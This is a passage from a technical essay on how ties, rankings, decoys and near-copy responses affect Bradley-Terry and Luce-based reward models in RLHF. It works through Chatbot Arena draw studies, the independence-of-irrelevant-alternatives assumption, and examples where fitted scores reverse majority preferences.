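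Both tie models make ties most likely between equally strong competitors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three public datasets from Chatbot Arena in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. They processed the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions more accurate for all four rating systems they tried, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

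They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 queries. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest queries and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly less common in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the query. This is good evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two AI models are equally capable, but weaker evidence against applying the tie models to single responses. Two AI models of very unequal ability may both answer an easy question correctly, and then their responses are about equal.

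Some judges also call ties more often than others. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), twelve language models repeated comparisons from a corpus of 13,952 pairs of arguments. Mistral-7B, a small model, called a tie in up to 92% of them when it had to reason step by step, whereas larger models called fewer. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, even though the tie category included cases where both responses were poor. The value of t, δ or θ therefore depends partly on the judge, and an analyst who pools several judges should probably let it vary between them.

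### How a way out changes the other choices

Counting a tie as half a win for each option recovers the forced-choice result only if undecided raters would have split evenly. Research on shoppers suggests they might not. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported in 2003 that letting people decline to choose weakened the compromise effect and strengthened the decoy effect. It also lowered the relative share of an option that was average on every attribute.

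Their explanation is that the no-choice option competes most directly with whatever people pick when they are unsure. A middling option is a safe choice for someone who must buy something, so it loses the most buyers when people can buy nothing instead. A decoy gives people a reason to prefer the option it resembles, which makes them less likely to buy nothing.

Average options matter most here, because a comparison of two responses can include one. Suppose response a is fairly accurate and fairly short, while b is very accurate but long. With a tie button, 30 raters pick a, 30 pick b and 40 call a tie. If 30 of those 40 would pick a when forced, the forced result is 60 to 40, but counting ties as halves predicts an even split. (These numbers are invented, and Dhar and Simonson studied purchases.)

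A "both bad" button could change raters' choices even if nobody pressed it. According to *Rejectable Choice Sets*, the mere presence of a no-choice option may change which of the other options consumers choose. One plausible reason is that a rater who can answer "both bad" has to judge whether each response is acceptable as well as which is better, and may give more weight to serious errors. If so, no way of handling the recorded ties would recover the choices raters would have made without the button.

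### Rankings and scores turned into pairs

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes splitting rankings into pairs as a common practice. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and for each pair, the annotator could also see the other two responses.

A well-known case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that labelers saw four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs. They graded each response individually on a scale of 1 to 7, then ranked them all. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and had a skip button. OpenAI dropped the ties and trained the reward model on the remaining pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The training data therefore looked strictly pairwise, although the labelers had ranked whole sets and could skip or tie.

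Earlier projects also departed from strict pairs. The labelers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) made four-way comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used two-way comparisons but let people express indifference, and excluded those cases when measuring how often labelers and researchers agreed.

Pairs taken from one ranking are not independent evidence. Four responses form six pairs, and independent choices on those pairs could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 rankings without ties. OpenAI found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, and fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

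A ranking of four responses can be treated as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If Luce's formula holds with fixed values at each step, x ends up above y with probability v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)), the same as in a direct choice between them, so the other responses do not distort the pairs taken from the ranking. But this argument applies IIA to sets of four and three, where the axiom has content and may be false.

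IIA is sufficient for this but not necessary, because the only requirement is that the order of x and y not depend on the other responses in view. The rater who eliminates responses by noticing faults violates IIA, yet x outlasts y with the same probability whether or not z is present. Pooled raters with mixed tastes, like the dog and cat lovers, can also violate IIA even though adding another response doesn't change how often they rank "dog" above "cat".

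Decoy and compromise effects could produce such a dependence. Suppose raters would split evenly between x and y if they saw only those two, but 60% place x higher when a slightly worse version of x is also on the screen. The fitted difference in scores is then 0.41 instead of zero. Collecting more rankings of the same four responses would not correct this, but the developer could detect it by varying which responses appear together and recording the full set shown each time.

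Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy updated in April, describes contests between two models at a time. Some pairs appear more often than others, so Arena reweights the votes. This corrects for the uneven pairing but doesn't remove the effect of the extra voting buttons.

Some developers score responses individually instead of comparing them. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a scoring rubric for each prompt before any response exists. Another model marks each response separately, answering "yes", "part" or "no" to each criterion, and also gives it an overall score. A developer could record a response that scores 0.8 as preferred to one that scores 0.6, but nobody chose between them, so there is no choice set and IIA does not apply.

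### Responses in view but not on offer

A screen can also show many options but let people choose between only two, which is the reverse of the tie button. The microwave-oven study could not isolate the effect of seeing an unavailable product, but Izakson, Yoo and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items*.

In the first experiment, 24 people first said how much they would pay for various consumer products. They then saw three products on each side of a screen for four seconds. One product on each side lit up, and they had 1.5 seconds to choose between those two. The choice set therefore contained only two of the six products in view.

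People tended to favour the product with the more valuable neighbours. The estimated odds of choosing the better product were about 1.25 times as high as in trials without neighbours when it had valuable neighbours and its rival had cheap ones, and about 0.58 times as high when the neighbours were swapped. Similar neighbours on both sides had no significant effect.

A second experiment replaced the choice with a bid. People saw three products for four seconds, then had three seconds to bid for the one that lit up.

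| Sample | Change in bid with low-value neighbours | Change in bid with high-value neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 101 people | −0.30 shekels | +0.20 shekels |
| Laboratory, 28 people | −0.48 shekels | +0.53 shekels |

The changes are relative to bids made beside neighbours of medium value. Each extra shekel in the neighbours' average value raised bids by only about 0.02 shekels online and 0.04 in the laboratory. The effect was larger in the fastest fifth of bids, at 0.08 online and 0.09 in the laboratory, and close to zero in the slowest fifth.

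Izakson and colleagues had expected contrast, in which valuable neighbours make a product look worse. They explain the opposite result by supposing that people form an expectation during the four seconds before they learn which product is on offer. That expectation initially biases them toward one side, but the bias matters less the longer they deliberate.

If this explanation is right, the effect should be weak in most comparisons of AI responses. Raters usually know from the start which two responses they can pick, and reading them takes much longer than a second and a half. The effect might be stronger if an interface showed several responses and only later asked raters about two of them, particularly if the raters were in a hurry.

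The study is less informative about whether it matters that people could not choose the neighbours. Izakson and colleagues conclude that it does, but they never made a neighbour available, so their conclusion relies on comparisons with other experiments. In one of those, by Kenway Louie and colleagues, people could choose any of the products, and a more valuable third option made them relatively less likely to choose the best one. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

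### A checklist for datasets

A dataset is strictly pairwise if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes.

1. Did a rater choose between responses? If the developer computed the preference from separate scores, there was no choice set.
2. Did the rater make a separate choice for each row? Several rows with the same prompt and rater may come from one ranking. A lack of cycles is a useful clue. A rater who makes three separate picks among three responses, and picks the better one 80% of the time, produces a cycle in 16% of cases. A ranking never does.
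3. Were the two responses the only answers the rater could give? The interface and the instructions are better evidence than the file, because developers often delete ties.
4. Did the rater have to answer? A skip button is a third option even if the file has no record of skipped pairs.
5. What else was on the screen? A model answer or an unavailable response doesn't stop the task from being strictly pairwise, but it may have influenced the choice, so the developer should record it with each label.

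## Applying scores fitted to pairs to larger sets of responses

IIA cannot be tested with pairwise data, but it becomes a substantive assumption when an analyst uses scores fitted to pairs to predict choices from larger sets. Analysts usually make these predictions with Luce's formula, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax, so the predictions satisfy IIA for every set, whether or not people's choices do.

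Xu and colleagues' example of pet lovers shows that pairwise choices don't determine choices from larger sets. If dog lovers also pick at random between "cat" and "feline", all three pairs split evenly. They would split the same way in a second population that has no interest in pets and always picks at random, so the three responses get equal scores in both populations, and the predictions are the same.

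| Options on offer | Share of "dog", pet lovers | Share of "dog", indifferent people | Share of "dog", softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "cat" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Dog", "cat" and "feline" | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| "Dog" and nine words for a cat | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The softmax is exactly right for the indifferent people but increasingly wrong for the pet lovers. The analyst could not tell from pairwise choices, however many there were, which population had supplied the data.

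### Choices from three that reverse the order

Errors also arise in the other direction, when a developer fits scores to choices from larger sets and uses them to judge single responses. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people like only one kind of message, 40% like only another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the kind they like. Let p₁ and p₂ be messages of the more popular kind and q a message of the other kind. When people choose among all three, the 60% split evenly between p₁ and p₂, so the shares are 0.3 for p₁, 0.3 for p₂ and 0.4 for q.

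Luce's formula can match these shares exactly, but only if q scores log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, higher than p₁. A language model trained to earn high scores would then write the kind of message that most people don't want. If people choose between only p₁ and q, p₁ wins 60% of the time and scores log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than q.

| Data used for the fit | Lead of p₁ over q | Predicted share of p₁ against q | Predicted share of q among all three |
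|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from the triple | −0.29 | 43% | 40% |
| Choices from pairs | 0.41 | 60% | 25% |
| Actual choices | – | 60% | 40% |

Each fit is accurate for the set size it was fitted to and wrong for the other. The pairwise fit badly underestimates q's share of the triple, but it ranks the popular kind first, which is what a developer needs if the model will give each user a single message.

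The same problem can occur when the sets vary. If both kinds had equal scores, the softmax would predict a random pick. The fit therefore scores the popular kind lower whenever people pick it from sets containing both kinds less often than random picking would. In the triple, random picking would choose the popular kind two-thirds of the time, but people choose it only 60% of the time. A mixed pair has one message of each kind, so random picking would choose each kind half the time, and the fit gives the higher score to whichever kind a majority prefers.

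Xu and colleagues prove this result for sets of three or more and confirm it in simulations where the starting model writes the popular kind of message 80% of the time. At that rate, the threshold for sets of four is about 66%, so a 60% majority is too small. A starting model that already favours what people want makes the failure more likely, because it fills the choice sets with popular messages and people's choices are split among them.

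They suggest that converting each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might be more robust. The obvious conversion records the picked message as preferred to each of the others, but this doesn't help in their example. Of 100 choices from the triple, 30 become records of p₁ beating q and 40 become records of q beating p₁, so q still leads. Splitting full rankings into pairs would work here, because the people who pick p₂ would also rank p₁ above q.

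### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tested this with real language models in 2023, using the question about Oppenheimer and the Nobel Prize. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one response from GPT-3.5, plus one from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. They instructed it to choose an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time, and it picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats.

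The researchers then trained a reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on each set and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on two responses per query agreed with the simulated annotators about 70% of the time, roughly the best possible when 30% of them prefer the other kind of answer. The model trained on four responses per query agreed less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

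The threshold explains the result. With three GPT-4 responses out of four, a random pick would come from GPT-4 75% of the time, and the annotators picked one only 70% of the time. Each GPT-4 response got about 23% of the choices, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response. If 80% of the annotators had wanted informative answers, the same arithmetic would have given the right order. (Xu and colleagues' own explanation contains a slip. They consider an annotator who picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5, and write that under IIA two more informative responses would raise this to 2/3. Luce's formula lowers it to 2/11.)

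The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators and models that are now several generations old, so it is best read as showing that the failure can occur in a working reward model. It does not measure how often the failure would occur across ordinary prompts, which depends on how many near-equivalent responses each query contains.

### Training methods that fail even on pairs

Two of the training methods that Xu and colleagues study go wrong with pairwise data too. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model's output reflect the range of preferences in a population. It adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, until the ratio of the model's probabilities of writing two messages matches the ratio of people's choices between them.

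Suppose there are 10 possible popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, and people prefer the popular message 60% of the time in every mixed pair. Each popular message must then be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If each unpopular message has a weight of 1, the popular messages have a total weight of 15 and the unpopular ones have a total weight of 100, so the model writes a popular message with probability 15/115, or about 13%.

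| Number of unpopular messages | Chance that the model writes the popular kind |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% |

The pairwise choices are the same in every row. IIA applies to the model because its probabilities must add up to one over every message it could write, which makes them Luce weights on one very large choice set. People offered all 110 messages would still pick the popular kind 60% of the time, but the method doesn't collect choices from the full set.

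Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) fails in the same way because it also relies on the model's own probabilities. It penalises the model unless the answer people picked is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because there are many more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one.

The standard method avoids this problem on pairs. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* gives the tuned model's probability for a response as proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the score. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and that kind scores higher by log 1.5, the tuned model writes it with odds of (0.8 × 1.5) to 0.2, or about 86% of the time. The number of unpopular messages makes no difference, because the starting model divides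 its 20% among them. Direct preference optimization also avoids the problem, because it compares each message's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the starting model.

### How a third response can change a fit to pairs

In the cases above, a third message matters because someone chose from a set of more than two or because a formula applies to such a set. A third response can also change the fitted order of two others when every rater saw only pairs.

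Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training minimises, up to a constant, an average over pairs of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the divergence can be zero for every pair at once, so with enough data the weights don't matter. If the model is wrong, the fit is a compromise (a projection, in their terms) that depends partly on which pairs are compared.

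They checked this on artificial data from two sources, one that followed the model and one that did not but had the same projection onto it. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to the same target for both sources. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first source and 6.6 for the second. More data brought the scores closer to the projection but did not remove the error in the model.

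*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the compromise reverses an order. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue therefore beats each of the other colours 60% of the time, while red always beats green. These choices break the product rule, so no scores fit all three pairs.

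The table shows the best Bradley-Terry fit for datasets with different numbers of comparisons involving green. The true probability of choosing red over blue is 40% in every case.

| Red against blue | Red against green | Blue against green | Fitted chance of choosing red over blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 45% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 58% |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 68% |

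Red does much better against green than blue does, and the model can reflect this only by scoring red above blue. Once the red-green and blue-green pairs each appear more than half as often as the red-blue pair, they outweigh the direct comparisons between red and blue, and red gets the higher score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They drew 2,048 pairwise choices from the simulated population, trained a reward model and then tuned the language model to name a favourite colour. The tuned model almost never answered "red" when the data covered only red and blue, but almost always did when the data also covered green.

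They describe this as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they formally define as Arrow's condition. The simulated people's choices do not violate Luce's condition. They chose only from pairs, and they picked blue over red 60% of the time in both datasets. Even if they chose from all three colours, 60% would pick blue and 40% red, so the odds between those two would not change. The reversal comes from the rule that combines the choices.

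In its strict form, Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the rankings, whereas the simulation adds an option. The example violates this form too. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit orders options by their average win rate, as the Borda count does. Blue would therefore overtake red if the two people who like red best changed their rankings only by moving green to last place.

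Whether red's lead is a mistake depends on what the scores are for. Three of the five people like blue best, but the other two like it least, and nobody puts red last. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda-like rules favour such consensus options, which may help explain why tuned models can feel like a "safe average". On this view, green is relevant because where people place it hints at how strongly they feel, but this hint is weak and depends on which other responses happen to be in the dataset.

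Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a maximal lottery, a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. A method that approximates this lottery produced "blue" almost every time in both simulations. Methods of this type use the pairwise preferences directly instead of reducing them to scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* shows that one such method gives the same result as score-based training when differences in scores can reproduce the pairwise preferences, so it has an advantage only when they cannot.

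### Near-copies and shared features

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, which can also change the mix of comparisons by accident. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the scores from the standard fit, even when the data include every pair's true win rate.

Suppose the dataset in the colour example also contains three more shades of blue that people cannot tell from the first, and every pair gets equally many comparisons. Red now beats its five rivals 52% of the time on average, and each blue beats its rivals 54% of the time. Blue is therefore back in the lead, although the extra shades add no information about what people like.

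Procaccia and colleagues also tried this with text. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions of romance highest. A model trained after they added near-copies of some descriptions scored descriptions of art highest. They designed the example to expose the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common such copies are in practice.

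Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so near-copies share one response's weight. With these weights, the scores in the Paris example hardly changed. In the colour example, if the four blues shared the weight of one colour, red would lead again, as it did before the copies were added. The remedy makes the fitted scores stable, but they can still contradict the majority.

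Even when each prompt has only two responses, a third response can affect how a reward model scores them, because the model uses the same features for every prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preferences that no single scale of scores can represent. Richer features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second, because the model can distinguish responses whose preferences form a cycle. On three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

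### When the pairwise order is enough

A reasonable defence of pairwise fitting is that chatbot users usually receive one response rather than choosing from a set of ten. A developer who generates ten candidates and sends the one with the highest score uses only the order of the scores. If that order matches the majority's pairwise preferences, it doesn't matter whether the softmax would correctly predict people's choices from all ten.

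Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, identify conditions under which the match is exact. When every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, the fit puts a response first if it wins all its comparisons, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the fit returns that ranking. Each win rate is then either zero or one, so ordering responses by average win rate is the same as ordering them by how many rivals they beat. Xiao and colleagues argue that collecting one label per pair is common practice, since a second would double the cost, and that this helps explain why RLHF works well.

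The theorem concerns the majority among the recorded labels, which is just the single label when each pair is labelled once. Suppose a different person, drawn at random from the population in the colour example, labels each pair. The labels match the population's majority order (blue, red, green) only 36% of the time. They put red first 40% of the time and form a cycle the remaining 24%. A reward model can average out some of this noise by pooling labels from similar prompts, but the pooled win rates then move back towards 60% and 40%, so the argument that relies on win rates of zero and one no longer applies.

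Xiao and colleagues' other result is more useful when several people label each pair. If the developer reduces each pair's labels to a majority verdict and fits the scores to those verdicts, the scores again depend on how many rivals each response beats. Blue then has two wins, red one and green none, which matches the majority order. Five labels per pair would give the correct verdict on blue against red only about 68% of the time, so close contests need many more labels. This method also discards the size of each majority, since 51% and 99% both become a win. The scores are therefore suitable for ranking responses but not for predicting choice probabilities, even within pairs.

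*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can match every pairwise majority if and only if those majorities contain no cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. A cycle among poor responses matters little to a developer who only wants the best one, provided one response still beats all the others.

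The reward model must also be flexible enough. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual fit can fail to match the majority order even if every pair is compared equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case in which the fit reverses a preference that every voter shares, although different weights would have matched the majority on every pair.

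Researchers have since proposed fixes. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that it respects both unanimous preferences and a consistent majority order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) writes the required orderings as constraints in a linear program. Any solution to its basic program has the same two properties but may not rank first a response that beats every other. When a stricter version of the program has a solution, that solution also ranks such a response first.

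The untested assumption does little harm if the developer needs only the order of the responses, the majority preferences are consistent, and the fitted scores recover those preferences. The scores will recover them if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and there is enough data, or if a flexible reward model is fitted to the majority verdict on every pair.

Standard RLHF depends on more than the order of the scores. The tuned model's probabilities depend on the exponential of the scores, so doubling every difference in score changes how often the model writes each response, even though the order stays the same. The formula for these probabilities doesn't predict how people would choose from a large set, so it would not be false if people violated IIA. But it does require the sizes of the score differences to be meaningful, and a fit that only gets the order right doesn't guarantee this. The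 penalty for drifting from the starting model determines how much the differences matter. With a very weak penalty, the tuned model nearly always writes the highest-scoring response, so almost only the order matters.

The defence fails when people choose from larger sets. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them or writes another. A developer who wants to predict which suggestions the agent will use needs choice probabilities for the whole list. If two of the suggestions are near-copies, scores fitted to pairs will probably overstate their combined share. The developer can measure by how much only with data on choices from lists of that kind.
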